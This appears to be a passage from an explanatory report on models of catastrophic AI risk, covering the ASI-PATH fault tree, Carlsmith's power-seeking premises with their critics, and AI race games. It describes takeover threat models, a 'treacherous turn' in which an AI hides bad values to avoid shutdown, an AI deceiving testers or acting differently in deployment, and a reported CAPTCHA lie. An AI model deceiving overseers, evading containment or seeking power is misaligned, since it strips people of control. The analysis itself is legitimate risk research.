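A fault tree does not show decisions, so Barrett and Baum combined theirs with an influence diagram. An influence diagram has boxes for both choices and uncertain events, with an arrow from each choice to the events whose probability it changes. For the house, a box labelled "fit a second alarm" would have an arrow to "the alarm fails" but none to "a fire starts".

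### The six conditions

Barrett and Baum modelled a single scenario in which people build a "seed AI", a system able to begin recursive self-improvement. The system improves itself until it is superintelligent, gains a decisive strategic advantage, and uses that advantage to cause a global catastrophe such as human extinction. Six conditions have to hold at once, so preventing any one of them would prevent the catastrophe.

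| Condition | Interventions that act on it |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence from takeoff is possible | None |
| Someone creates a seed AI | Review boards |
| Containment fails | Review boards, human enhancement, confinement, AIs restraining other AIs |
| Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail | Safety research |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | None |
| Nothing deters the AI | None |

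A seed AI could be an AGI, a specialist in AI research that is worse than people at most other things, a partial imitation of the human brain, or a complete emulation of one. Review boards would evaluate projects to build a seed AI and try to stop or redirect the dangerous ones, as the US government does with some risky biomedical research. Barrett and Baum drew a separate arrow to each type of project because a board might be more effective against some than others. A brain-imitation project might need a large, dedicated team, which would make it easier to stop than an AI that emerged from existing computer networks. A board could also miss secret projects, and it would need a treaty to have any say over foreign ones.

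Containment includes both limits on takeoff and measures that stop an existing superintelligence from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Barrett and Baum divide takeoffs into hard and soft, and again by whether the AI gains from more hardware, faster hardware or better software. (The growth equations for r cover only the software cases.) Human enhancement, for example through brain-computer interfaces, affects only soft takeoffs, because even enhanced people could not keep up with a hard one. Confinement, meaning restrictions that developers build into the AI's own hardware or software, affects the chance that a superintelligence escapes, as does using AIs to restrain other AIs. Review boards appear here again because they could require projects to have some form of containment. None of the five interventions has an arrow to hard takeoff. Barrett and Baum didn't mean their arrows to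 be complete, but they conclude that a hard takeoff would make the seed AI's original design especially important.

Their text is unclear about how the two kinds of containment combine. They write that containment fails if takeoff limits fail *or* superintelligence containment fails, but their next sentence requires that the AI takes off *and* that nothing contains the resulting superintelligence. The second version makes more sense, since a superintelligence that stays contained gains no decisive advantage. If each kind of containment has an independent 50% chance of failing, the overall chance of failure is 25% if both must fail and 75% if either failure is enough.

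The fourth condition depends on what people do about the AI's goals. Some researchers wanted to prove mathematically, before launch, that the goals would stay safe. Others wanted to shape the goals during takeoff through reward and punishment, which is possible only if the takeoff is soft. Barrett and Baum add a third category for all other approaches. Each of the three can fail in five ways: nobody tries it, the theory is wrong, the developers make a mistake in applying it, an adversary interferes, or something else goes wrong. Each failure can happen before or during takeoff. Safety research could therefore help in 30 places, and it might help much more in some than in others.

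Deterrence matters less in the model. Bostrom argues that nobody could deter an AI with a decisive strategic advantage, and *AI Survival Stories* similarly argues that deterrence works only between parties of somewhat comparable power. If this is right, the sixth condition, that deterrence fails, holds almost by definition once containment has failed.

Barrett and Baum also assume, without endorsing the view, that humanity's loss of control over its future is not a catastrophe in itself. For anyone who thinks it is, a catastrophe requires only the first three conditions, so the risk is higher.

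### Doubt about the gates

Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities because they thought that estimating them properly would take much more research. They also recorded doubt about two of their gates, labelling them "AND/OR?" because researchers disagreed about what makes an AI's goals safe.

One of these gates joins the failure of safety measures before launch to the failure of safety measures during takeoff. The goals turn out unsafe only when both fail if it is an AND gate, but when either fails if it is an OR gate. An OR gate would fit if, for instance, people could correct the AI during takeoff only when its designers had already made it open to correction. The other uncertain gate concerns what developers build in before launch, such as safe goals and stable goals. Safe goals may be useless if self-improvement later changes them. Since each gate could be either type, the model has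 four versions, and an analyst can run them all and weight the results by how plausible each version seems.

The numbers in this example are purely illustrative. Suppose the chance is 80% that superintelligence from takeoff is possible, 50% that someone creates a seed AI, 50% that containment fails, 90% that the AI does not make its own goals safe and 90% that nothing deters it, each given the conditions before it. These multiply to 16.2%. Suppose also that human attempts to make the AI's goals safe include measures before launch, which fail 50% of the time, and measures during takeoff, which independently fail 40% of the time. If the gate is AND, human attempts fail only when both sets of measures fail, which happens 20% of the time, and the risk of catastrophe is 3.2%. If the gate is OR, they fail when either set fails, which happens 70% of the time, and the risk is 11.3%.

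One policy, safety research, lowers the chance that measures before launch fail from 50% to 25%. Another, review boards, lowers the chance that someone creates a seed AI from 50% to 35%.

| Policy | Risk if the gate is AND | Risk if the gate is OR |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.2% | 11.3% |
| Safety research | 1.6% | 8.9% |
| Review boards | 2.3% | 7.9% |

Safety research is the better policy if the gate is AND. If it is OR, the AI can still go wrong during takeoff despite good earlier work, and review boards do better because they prevent some projects from starting. On these numbers, anyone who thinks OR is more than 40% likely should prefer review boards. Two people who agree on every probability in the tree could therefore recommend different policies because they disagree about the gate.

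A companion paper, *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development Process* (Barrett and Baum 2017), recommends valuing research by how much it improves decisions. In the example, someone who thinks AND and OR equally likely would choose review boards and lower the risk by 2.2 percentage points on average. Someone who could first learn which gate is right, and choose accordingly, would lower it by 2.5 points on average. For this choice, learning which gate is right is therefore worth at most a further 0.3-point reduction in risk.

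All this assumes that the two kinds of safety measure fail independently. Jackson and colleagues warn that most current risk models assume independence and that this is rarely justified, because AI capabilities tend to rise together. An AI that was good at deceiving people might defeat the measures both before launch and during takeoff. If the two failures overlapped as much as possible, the risk would be 6.5% with AND and 8.1% with OR, so the choice of gate would matter much less than it does under independence.

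### Bostrom and Goertzel in the model

In *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) used a published disagreement between Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel to put numbers into ASI-PATH. They chose three points of dispute, each of which affects one condition.

The first is whether people would notice in time that an AI had bad values. Bostrom describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak so that people don't reprogram it or shut it down, then strikes once it is strong enough. Goertzel thinks that an AI less intelligent than people would find it too hard to keep up the deception, so it would show its bad values before it learned to hide them. Baum and colleagues call this the "sordid stumble". Whether people would notice in time matters for containment because an AI is easier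 to contain if they catch it early.

Bostrom and Goertzel also disagree about how hard it is to give an AI good values. Bostrom points out that human values are complicated, and that it would be easier to build an AI whose only goal was to count grains of sand. Goertzel expects human values to be harder to learn than most concepts, but not extraordinarily hard. Baum and colleagues add that nearly everyone has tolerable values while almost nobody could take over the world, so good values may be easier to achieve than the ability to take over. They concede that AI minds could differ from human ones in this respect.

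The last dispute is about whether an AI with bad values would improve them by itself. Bostrom expects it to protect its existing goals, since its future self is more likely to achieve them if it still has them. Goertzel suggests that nearly all superintelligent minds would converge on the same values, such as joy, growth and choice, but he admits that values this abstract could permit much that people today would find abhorrent.

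Baum and colleagues estimated the probabilities from the two men's writings, and chose the weights according to whose arguments they found more convincing.

| Condition | Bostrom's position | Goertzel's position | Weight on Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 60% | 50% | 10% |
| Human attempts at safe goals fail | 90% | 40% | 30% |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | 95% | 50% | 90% |

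They set the other three conditions to 100% for convenience. The risk of catastrophe is then 51% on Bostrom's numbers and 10% on Goertzel's. The weights in the table give 25%, and equal weights give 26%.

The treacherous turn contributes least to the gap between the experts. Replacing Goertzel's number with Bostrom's multiplies the risk by 1.2 for containment, 2.25 for human attempts at safe goals and 1.9 for the AI's own changes to its goals. But the low figure for containment reflects a judgement by Baum and colleagues, who allowed a difference of only 10 percentage points because deception is one of several things that affect containment. Someone who thinks containment depends mainly on deception would allow a much larger difference.

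The 25% estimate is the least useful result. In their companion paper, Barrett and Baum advise against merging experts' estimates when the experts start from different fundamental assumptions, because the merged number hides the disagreement. That advice seems to apply here, at least to the question of whether superintelligent minds converge on shared values. Baum and colleagues also think that 25% is probably too high, because the creation of a seed AI is far from certain, and that some of their estimates could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. Bostrom and Goertzel could both be mistaken, and allowing for other positions could move the estimate to almost anywhere between 0 and 100%.

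The model is more informative about how strictly to confine an AI. Strict confinement makes containment less likely to fail, but it may also make unsafe goals more likely, because an isolated AI has fewer chances to learn values from people. Bostrom has proposed a single international project whose scientists would be physically isolated from the rest of the world, while Goertzel favours an open project in which the AI interacts with many people. Baum and colleagues did not estimate the size of either effect, so they could not recommend how strict confinement should be.

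The difference between their numbers may explain why the two men disagree. Suppose that strict confinement lowered the chance of containment failing by 10 percentage points but, because people would learn less, raised by 10 points the chance that human attempts at safe goals fail. On Bostrom's numbers, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 51% to 48%. On Goertzel's, it would stay at 10%, and if the lost learning raised the chance of failure by more than 10 points, strict confinement would increase the risk. Someone who already expects attempts at safe goals to fail would see little harm in isolating the AI.

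Baum and colleagues suggested that developers might avoid the trade-off by giving the confined AI a large collection of human decisions and ethical reflections. Language models have since learned a great deal about human values from written text, so isolation may limit learning less than Goertzel feared. However, an AI that has learned about human values won't necessarily act on them.

Barrett and Baum's companion paper also compares safety research with relinquishment, which means giving up the development of superintelligence. Relinquishment might lower the risk a great deal, but it would be expensive for governments to enforce, and everyone would lose the technology's benefits. Safety research costs much less, so it could reduce the risk more per dollar. Barrett and Baum compare risk reduction per dollar to avoid putting a price on human extinction, for which published estimates run from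 $600 trillion to infinity. Their method shows how to spend a fixed budget, but not whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In their account, safety research fails to prevent the catastrophe if it takes longer than building superintelligence.

### What the choice of scenario leaves out

ASI-PATH builds in the assumption that AI is powerful by covering only self-improving AI that gains a decisive strategic advantage. If takeoff to superintelligence is impossible, the model gives a risk of zero, which is correct for this scenario but would be seriously misleading as an estimate of the risk from AI in general. The simpler fault tree in Barrett and Baum's companion paper is slightly broader because it has an OR gate that also covers people building a superintelligence directly, but it still requires a decisive strategic advantage.

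*Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) argues that writers on AI risk had focused too much on this one story. An AI that was good enough at biological warfare, hacking or manipulating people could be dangerous even if it were unimpressive at everything else. It would not need to dominate the world either, only to have what Sotala calls a "major strategic advantage", which is enough to threaten a global catastrophe with ten million or more deaths. The AI might not have to escape, because its owners could release it to make money or let it run a company. An AI that only gave advice could end up in charge if its advice had always been right and no employee dared to ignore it.

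Adding these possibilities would require an OR gate above the whole of ASI-PATH, which could only raise the total risk or leave it unchanged. Joseph Carlsmith's chain of premises, for example, reaches catastrophe without an intelligence explosion. The experts at a workshop held by Jackson and colleagues had a similar concern about risk models in general. A model that covers only some scenarios gives a lower bound on the risk, which can help to compare policies but is a poor basis for declaring a system safe.

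Baum later stopped using the concept of superintelligence for this purpose. *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (Baum, 2024) lists six capabilities that might let AI take over: increasing its own intelligence, strategic planning, manipulating people, hacking, technological research and economic productivity. A seventh characteristic, dangerous goals, would make the takeover catastrophic. Baum also considers a gradual takeover, in which people automate more and more of the economy until they can no longer manage without the AI.

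Baum judged that the language models of the time fell well short, above all in planning. Asked for a sentence that still made sense with its words in reverse order, GPT-4 had offered "We need both to survive." That assessment is now out of date. Jackson and colleagues list finding software vulnerabilities and carrying out complex plans autonomously among the abilities of current models. Baum also wrote that it would be a much bigger concern if language models did most of the leading research on language models. AI does a growing share of that research, but people still direct most of it.

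Parts of ASI-PATH are also out of date. The tree has a branch for whole brain emulation, but the AI that now helps with AI research was trained mainly on text and code, without brain scans. The line between "before launch" and "during takeoff" has blurred because laboratories release one model after another and use each to help build the next. Companies mostly sell access to their best models instead of confining them, which is closer to Sotala's voluntary release than to an escape.

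The 10% weight on the treacherous turn also looks too low, though the evidence gives little indication of how much higher it should be. Baum and colleagues chose 10% partly because the AI of 2017 was nowhere near able to outwit people with elaborate lies. Baum's later paper describes a language model that persuaded a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a test websites use to block bots, by claiming to have a vision impairment. So AI can deceive people long before it is superintelligent. On the other hand, telling one lie is far easier than hiding bad values for years, and the incident, which was published by the model's developer, OpenAI, is just the sort of early stumble that Goertzel predicted.

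Researchers can now test some of what Barrett and Baum had to leave blank. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) divides the risk into misaligned motives, harmful capabilities and evasion of monitoring, and measures 13 aspects of them. These three parts correspond loosely to the conditions on goals, takeoff and containment in ASI-PATH. Turning test results into probabilities is still difficult. Jackson and colleagues also found no agreement on whether fault trees or another kind of model suits AI best. They suggest checking whether different models rank policies in the same order, even if their risk estimates differ.

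Governments have meanwhile introduced measures weaker than Barrett and Baum's review boards, which would have had the power to disallow a project. As *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) notes, California's law SB 53 requires leading developers to publish safety frameworks that assess catastrophic risks, including loss of control, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has developers evaluate and reduce systemic risks. In 2024 Baum thought that measures as aggressive as review boards might be unwarranted unless warning signs appeared, and named growth in the takeover capabilities as one such sign. Several of those capabilities have grown a great deal since then, so by Baum's standard the case for stricter measures is now stronger, whether or not superintelligence is on the way.

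## Carlsmith's six premises: catastrophe without an intelligence explosion

Barrett and Baum's fault tree gives a risk of zero if AI never takes off to superintelligence. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that people could permanently lose control to AI without such a takeoff. His report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), first made public in April 2021, divides the route to catastrophe into six premises and gives each a probability. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, treat power-seeking as one of two influential arguments for catastrophic risk from AI, the other being an argument that relies on an intelligence explosion.

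### The premises and their probabilities

Carlsmith is concerned with AI that has three properties. It outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives. And it understands the world well enough to work out what it would gain from more computing power, or from stopping people from switching it off. He calls AI with all three properties an APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) system. DeepMind's AlphaGo plans, but it isn't an APS system because it models only the game of Go.

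All six premises are about what happens by 2070, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Building ones that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that will, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
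| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically cuts the value of humanity's possible futures | 95% | 5.1% |

The third premise is less likely than it may sound, because a system with imperfect goals can still be safe if it avoids seeking power in the situations it actually encounters. Carlsmith thought that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that ordinary testing would catch many problems unless the AI was deceiving its testers. But developers choose systems by how they behave, without directly controlling or understanding their objectives.

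A trillion dollars is roughly the damage of six Hurricane Katrinas. Carlsmith expected smaller failures to come first and give people strong reasons to prevent one this large, but he also expected the least careful developers to continue anyway and put pressure on the rest. Damage on this scale is still very far from the disempowerment of everyone, so he put the fifth premise below 50%.

Carlsmith rounded the product to 5% and would have added a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't quite fit the premises. Using low and high guesses for each premise, he got overall probabilities ranging from about 1% to about 40%.

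### Why he raised the estimate

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying that his estimate was now above 10%. In an essay a year later, he explained why he thought his original 5% was too low. If the overall risk is 5% and there is a 65% chance that people build APS systems, then the risk once they exist is only about 8%. That implied he would look at machines better than any human at science, strategy and persuasion and feel 92% sure that everything would be fine, but he expected to be much more frightened than that. A reader of the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* had already objected that 95% was a lot of confidence in avoiding disaster.

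So the revision came mainly from comparing the total with another of his own judgements. An obvious objection is that fear is a poor measure of risk, and Carlsmith grants that someone with a phobia of flying shouldn't raise their estimate of the chance of a crash because they know they will panic on board. He trusts his future self here because he will have seen more evidence by then, which is reasonable but hard for anyone else to check. The note gives no new figures for the premises, but they wouldn't have to change much to bring the product to 10%. Raising premises 3 and 5 from 40% to 50%, and premise 4 from 65% to 81%, would be enough.

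The evidence for the first two premises has since grown stronger. Companies now sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks, and these agents keep getting better at tasks such as hacking. Treating both premises as certain and keeping Carlsmith's other four numbers gives a 9.9% probability of catastrophe.

### How much power he assumes

Carlsmith's argument assumes much less AI capability than most of the other models do. An APS system can be worse than people at many things, and he says it need not be AGI or superintelligent. His argument doesn't assume any particular speed of progress either. He distinguishes fast, discontinuous and concentrated takeoffs from intelligence explosions and recursive self-improvement, and assumes none of them. He does think rapid progress would leave less time to correct mistakes.

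Most of the assumption about AI's power is in premise 5, though some is in the definition of an APS system and some in the trillion-dollar threshold of premise 4. Halving premise 5 to 20% lowers the total to 2.6%, and doubling it to 80% raises the total to 10.3%. Even certainty that the AI would win gives only 12.8%, because the other premises could still fail. Lowering premise 5 can change the total by a much larger factor than raising it can. For example, giving it a 1% chance reduces the total to 0.13%.

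The definition of APS systems also affects premise 5. A low bar for capability makes premise 1 easier to satisfy, but it means that weaker systems count as APS systems, and these would have more trouble taking over. Carlsmith warns readers to allow for this.

Carlsmith takes the obstacles to a takeover seriously. An AI that is better than the best individual isn't necessarily better than the best organisations with the best tools, which may include other AI. It would also need money, computing power and secrecy, but chip factories cost billions of dollars and are hard to hide. Still, no single system has to rule the world for people to lose control, just as chimpanzees are at humanity's mercy though no single human rules them. If most of the strongest systems were seeking power and also ran most of science and the economy, people could lose control even while the systems competed with one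 another.

Early failures in weak systems, which Carlsmith calls warning shots, might prompt people to fix the problem in time, but he gives several reasons not to count on this. Penalising an AI for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that people detect. More capable systems will be better at predicting what people will catch, so the warnings could stop while the problem remains. Some developers may also carry on despite the warnings, much as global warming has continued even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896.

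### Does more intelligence bring more power?

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts doubts that greater intelligence would give an AI enough power to take over. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob owes his power to knowledge and cooperation built up by other people over generations. Similarly, the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann's help, so we shouldn't expect an AI somewhat smarter than him to build better weapons on its own.

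This is a good argument against one slightly superhuman system taking over the world, but it is much weaker against a large number of them. The hundreds of thousands of copies in Eth and Davidson's scenario would be comparable in number to the Manhattan Project's staff. Grace concedes that AI would probably be better than people at absorbing knowledge and coordinating, and she considers the total amount of AI labour an open empirical question.

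She also points out that intelligence is only one source of power, alongside money, allies, legal rights and trust. By her rough figures, people with an IQ of 130 earn only $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. An AI that has no property or income and that people distrust might gain power slowly or not at all, especially if people have AI tools that are nearly as capable. As with an oracle, though, these limits last only as long as someone accepts the drawbacks of keeping them.

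In a clever objection, Grace reruns the argument with corporations in place of AI. Corporations pursue goals that differ from the public's, do things no individual could, and seek power, yet people mostly keep them under control. Carlsmith had partly anticipated this, writing that corporations depend on human abilities and values, while a fully non-human corporation would not. Grace responds to replies of this kind that the original argument should then include the difference as a premise. That seems right, and including it would make premise 5 easier to judge, because people can observe how much of the economy still needs human workers.

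She concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but doesn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely. Carlsmith's estimate of 5% or 10% is compatible with that.

### Would AI want that much power?

Carlsmith kept the same six premises when he restated the argument in a 2025 book chapter. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the chapter's case for premises 3 and 4 has a gap. Power is useful for many goals, but an agent won't necessarily pursue it, let alone pursue enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he still wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law.

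Supporters of the argument often cite a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Roughly, if an agent's values are shuffled among outcomes, most of the shuffled versions favour keeping options open, and therefore avoiding shutdown. Thorstad replies that this is weak evidence about the values an agent will actually have. Most ways of shuffling a kind person's values would produce a criminal, but it isn't mere luck that the person is kind. This seems a strong objection to relying on the theorem alone, because the argument depends on which values training tends to produce, and the theorem doesn't model training.

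His evidence about training is weaker. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer sooner, and it refused for good moral reasons. This shows that the model understands the instruction better than the literal-minded machines in older thought experiments, but it is poor evidence of what a system would do with real tools, a long task and a reward for finishing. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) adds to Carlsmith's argument the precondition that some systems will know whether they are in training or deployment. Such a system might give the right answer in training but not in deployment.

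Thorstad also asks for more than Carlsmith needs. He wants proof that many agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity if they succeeded. Carlsmith's premise 5 concerns the combined effect of many systems, each of which might want only a modest share of power. But modest grabs for power are easier to correct, so this reply makes premise 4 more plausible and premise 5 somewhat less plausible.

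### The trouble with multiplying

Multiplying the probabilities of many premises tends to produce a small number. Someone who gives no premise more than 90% can get at most 53% from six premises, or 35% from ten. Carlsmith tried a three-premise version, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He put little weight on this check because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

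Correlation can matter even more. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careless or careful. In a careless world, premises 3, 4 and 5 have independent chances of 70%, 90% and 70%, and in a careful one the chances are 10%, 40% and 10%. The averages are 40%, 65% and 40%, the same as Carlsmith's figures. But if premise 3 is true, the world is probably careless, so the chance of premise 4 rises to 84%, and if that is true too, the chance of premise 5 rises to 66%. The probability that all six premises are true is then 11% instead of 5.1%. Carlsmith meant each of his probabilities to take the earlier premises into account, and if they do, multiplying them is correct. But people find it hard to imagine learning that a premise is true, so they may give a number closer to the average.

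Carlsmith calls his estimate a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI before 2070, because catastrophe could also happen in ways his premises don't cover. For example, someone might build an APS system out of curiosity, without strong incentives, or weaker systems might seek power. The estimate also leaves out people misusing AI and slower ways of losing control that involve no power-seeking.

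Carlsmith replies that using fewer premises can hide conditions that must hold. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who found Carlsmith's 5% estimate much too low in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, thought that survival needed many things to go right. If it needs three independent things, each 70% likely, the chance of survival is 34%. An outcome tends to look unlikely when it is written as a chain of conditions, so it helps to write both catastrophe and survival that way.

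### How far other estimates differ

Twelve reviewers of the report gave overall probabilities from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with seven below 5%. Open Philanthropy later paid for a review by superforecasters, people with strong records on shorter-range predictions. Carlsmith published their May 2023 answers in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The table compares their answers with his own and those of two reviewers, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote AI 2027, and Thorstad.

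| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Kokotajlo | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible | 65% | 80% | 77% | 75% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| 3. Alignment is harder | 40% | 58% | 75% | 0.1% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar damage | 65% | 25% | 90% | 30% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 95% | 0.5% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 98% | 98% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% | 44% | 0.00002% |
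| Stated total | 5% | 1% | 65% | 0.00002% |

The superforecasters gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did. Their overall estimate is lower mainly because their probability for premise 5 is one-eighth of his. Thorstad's probabilities differ from Carlsmith's by a factor of 80 on premise 5 and 400 on premise 3.

Kokotajlo and the superforecasters both gave totals well above the product of the probabilities they assigned to the premises, as critics of multiplication would expect. But the gaps could also arise because Kokotajlo was considering routes to catastrophe outside the six premises, and because the superforecasters' figures are medians, which need not multiply to the median total.

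Carlsmith lowered his estimate only slightly in response. The superforecasters' written arguments hadn't persuaded him, and their record on questions this distant is unproven. He also regards premise 6 as largely a question of ethics, where forecasting skill carries less authority. Replacing their 40% on that premise with his 95% would raise their product only to 0.5%, so the disagreement about power matters more.

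### What policy the argument supports

Carlsmith deliberately did not discuss what anyone should do. But because he multiplies the probabilities of his premises, halving any one of them halves the total, and a government can start with whichever is easiest to lower. Using specialised tools instead of strategic agents where the tools work equally well would weaken premise 2. Alignment research addresses premise 3, and testing and liability rules address premise 4. Premise 5 depends on monitoring, computer security, and limits on what AI can control without a person's approval. The case for these policies doesn't depend on superintelligence being possible, and rules that covered only superintelligent systems would miss many of the systems Carlsmith worries about.

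Carlsmith's estimate covers only the period up to 2070, so it can exaggerate the value of delay. A ban that lasted until 2070 would reduce his figure to zero, even if companies built the same dangerous systems in 2071. A better test of a policy is whether it lowers the risk once APS systems exist, which was about 8% on his original numbers. A pause would lower this risk if people used the time to make premises 3, 4 or 5 less likely. The model doesn't estimate how much they would achieve or account for the benefits they would give up, so it can't settle whether a ban is worthwhile.

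Thorstad argues that existential risk from AI now gets enough political attention to require a correspondingly strong argument, and that doubts about the risk make poverty, global health and climate change relatively more urgent. More expensive policies need stronger arguments. Testing and monitoring still seem worth their cost at the superforecasters' estimate of 1%, given what they might prevent, but at Thorstad's estimate of one in five million they would have to be justified by preventing ordinary harms such as fraud and hacking.

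## Race models: what a winner-takes-all prize does to safety

Carlsmith expected the least careful AI developers to continue after early accidents and put pressure on the rest. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had already modeled this kind of pressure as a game in which several teams compete to build the first AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The researchers assumed that the first AI would be very powerful, and asked how much safety the teams would give up to build it first.

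### How the game works

The game has five quantities:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
- s is the team's safety level, which it chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- µ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. A team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. Dropping every precaution adds only 1 to the score, which rarely changes the winner if capabilities range up to 10, but always beats a fully cautious rival if they range up to 0.1.
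- e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing to another.

Only the winning team's safety level, s, affects the outcome. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − e if another team wins and that team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. At e = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

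Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level. If two teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, they choose the same safety level, s, and each wins half the time. If one team then lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/µ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth s × (1 − e), so the better odds raise its expected payoff by 0.01 × s × e/µ. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and each of those wins is now 0.01 more likely to end in disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain and the loss are equal when s = µ/(2e).

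With µ = 1 and e = 1, both teams choose s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If µ rises to 2, cutting corners gains so little that both choose complete safety (s = 1). With n teams, each chooses s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

### Why knowing more can be dangerous

Suppose µ = 2 and e = 1, and two teams happen to have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2. If they know nothing, both are completely safe and the stronger team wins without risk.

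If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(1 + e), which is half its capability here. The stronger team still wins, but with a safety level of 0.75, so the chance of disaster is 25%.

If both capabilities are public, the weaker team drops all precautions and scores 1.2, because at e = 1 it regards defeat as no better than disaster. To stay ahead, the stronger team must limit its safety level to 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If the weaker team's capability were 0.4, the leader would know it could win with complete safety.

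Public information therefore helps when teams are far apart and hurts when they are close. Averaged over all possible capabilities with µ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
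| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

When each team knows only its own capability, a team that knows it is weak takes more risks. But it wins only if all the others are weak too, which becomes rarer as µ rises. Close races, the source of danger when capabilities are public, become rare more slowly. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 4, the risk is 8% if capabilities are private and 23% if they are public. The order can reverse when both µ and e are low. At µ = 1 and e = 0.5, the risk is 56% with private information and 42% with public information.

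More teams usually mean more danger. But with private information, µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1% with five, because the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak.

Armstrong and colleagues suggested building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. They were more cautious about secrecy, since hiding capabilities could make it harder for teams to trust one another.

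### What second place is worth

The first team to finish decides the outcome for everyone, and when e is high the losers get almost nothing even if all goes well. The word "enmity" is slightly misleading, because two friendly companies would behave like enemies if the first to finish took the whole market, and two hostile states might behave calmly if finishing a year late did them little harm. Halving e in the table lowers the risk for five uninformed teams from 60% to 20%.

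*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes an explicit value for second place. If AGI is worth V and is aligned with probability π, the first company to deploy it expects (1 − S) × π × V, minus its investment and the expected loss from a catastrophe. S is the follower's share of the market, which the paper assumes is near zero for AGI. If the follower receives its share of the same V and suffers the same catastrophe, the expected loss cancels out when a company compares leading with following, and the advantage of leading is (1 − 2S) × π × V minus the investment. Leading can therefore be attractive when S is zero, however terrible the catastrophe would be, but the incentive to hurry nearly disappears as S approaches one half.

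*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps Armstrong's payoffs but lets luck affect who wins, so the best team can lose. Its decisiveness parameter, m, sets how much a small lead improves a team's chance of winning. A team that leads by 0.1 in score wins 52% of the time at m = 1, 65% at m = 6 and 99% at m = 50. Armstrong's game is the extreme case in which the team with the higher score always wins.

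Greater decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, because cutting corners then does more to raise a team's chance of winning. Decisiveness also determines whether openness is harmful. In their main example, Armstrong's surprising result that public information is riskier than private information holds only when m is above about 6. At lower values, knowing who is ahead makes the race safer, because closely matched rivals have less to gain from cutting corners.

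Emery-Xu, Park and Trager illustrate this with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own quickly. In 1961 it learned that the Soviets had only four, while it had 40. Better information might have slowed that race. But the launch of Sputnik in 1957 revealed that the two countries were close in space technology, and the United States sped up. These cases fit the model, but they mostly concern speed and spending, so they provide little evidence of how much safety either side gave up.

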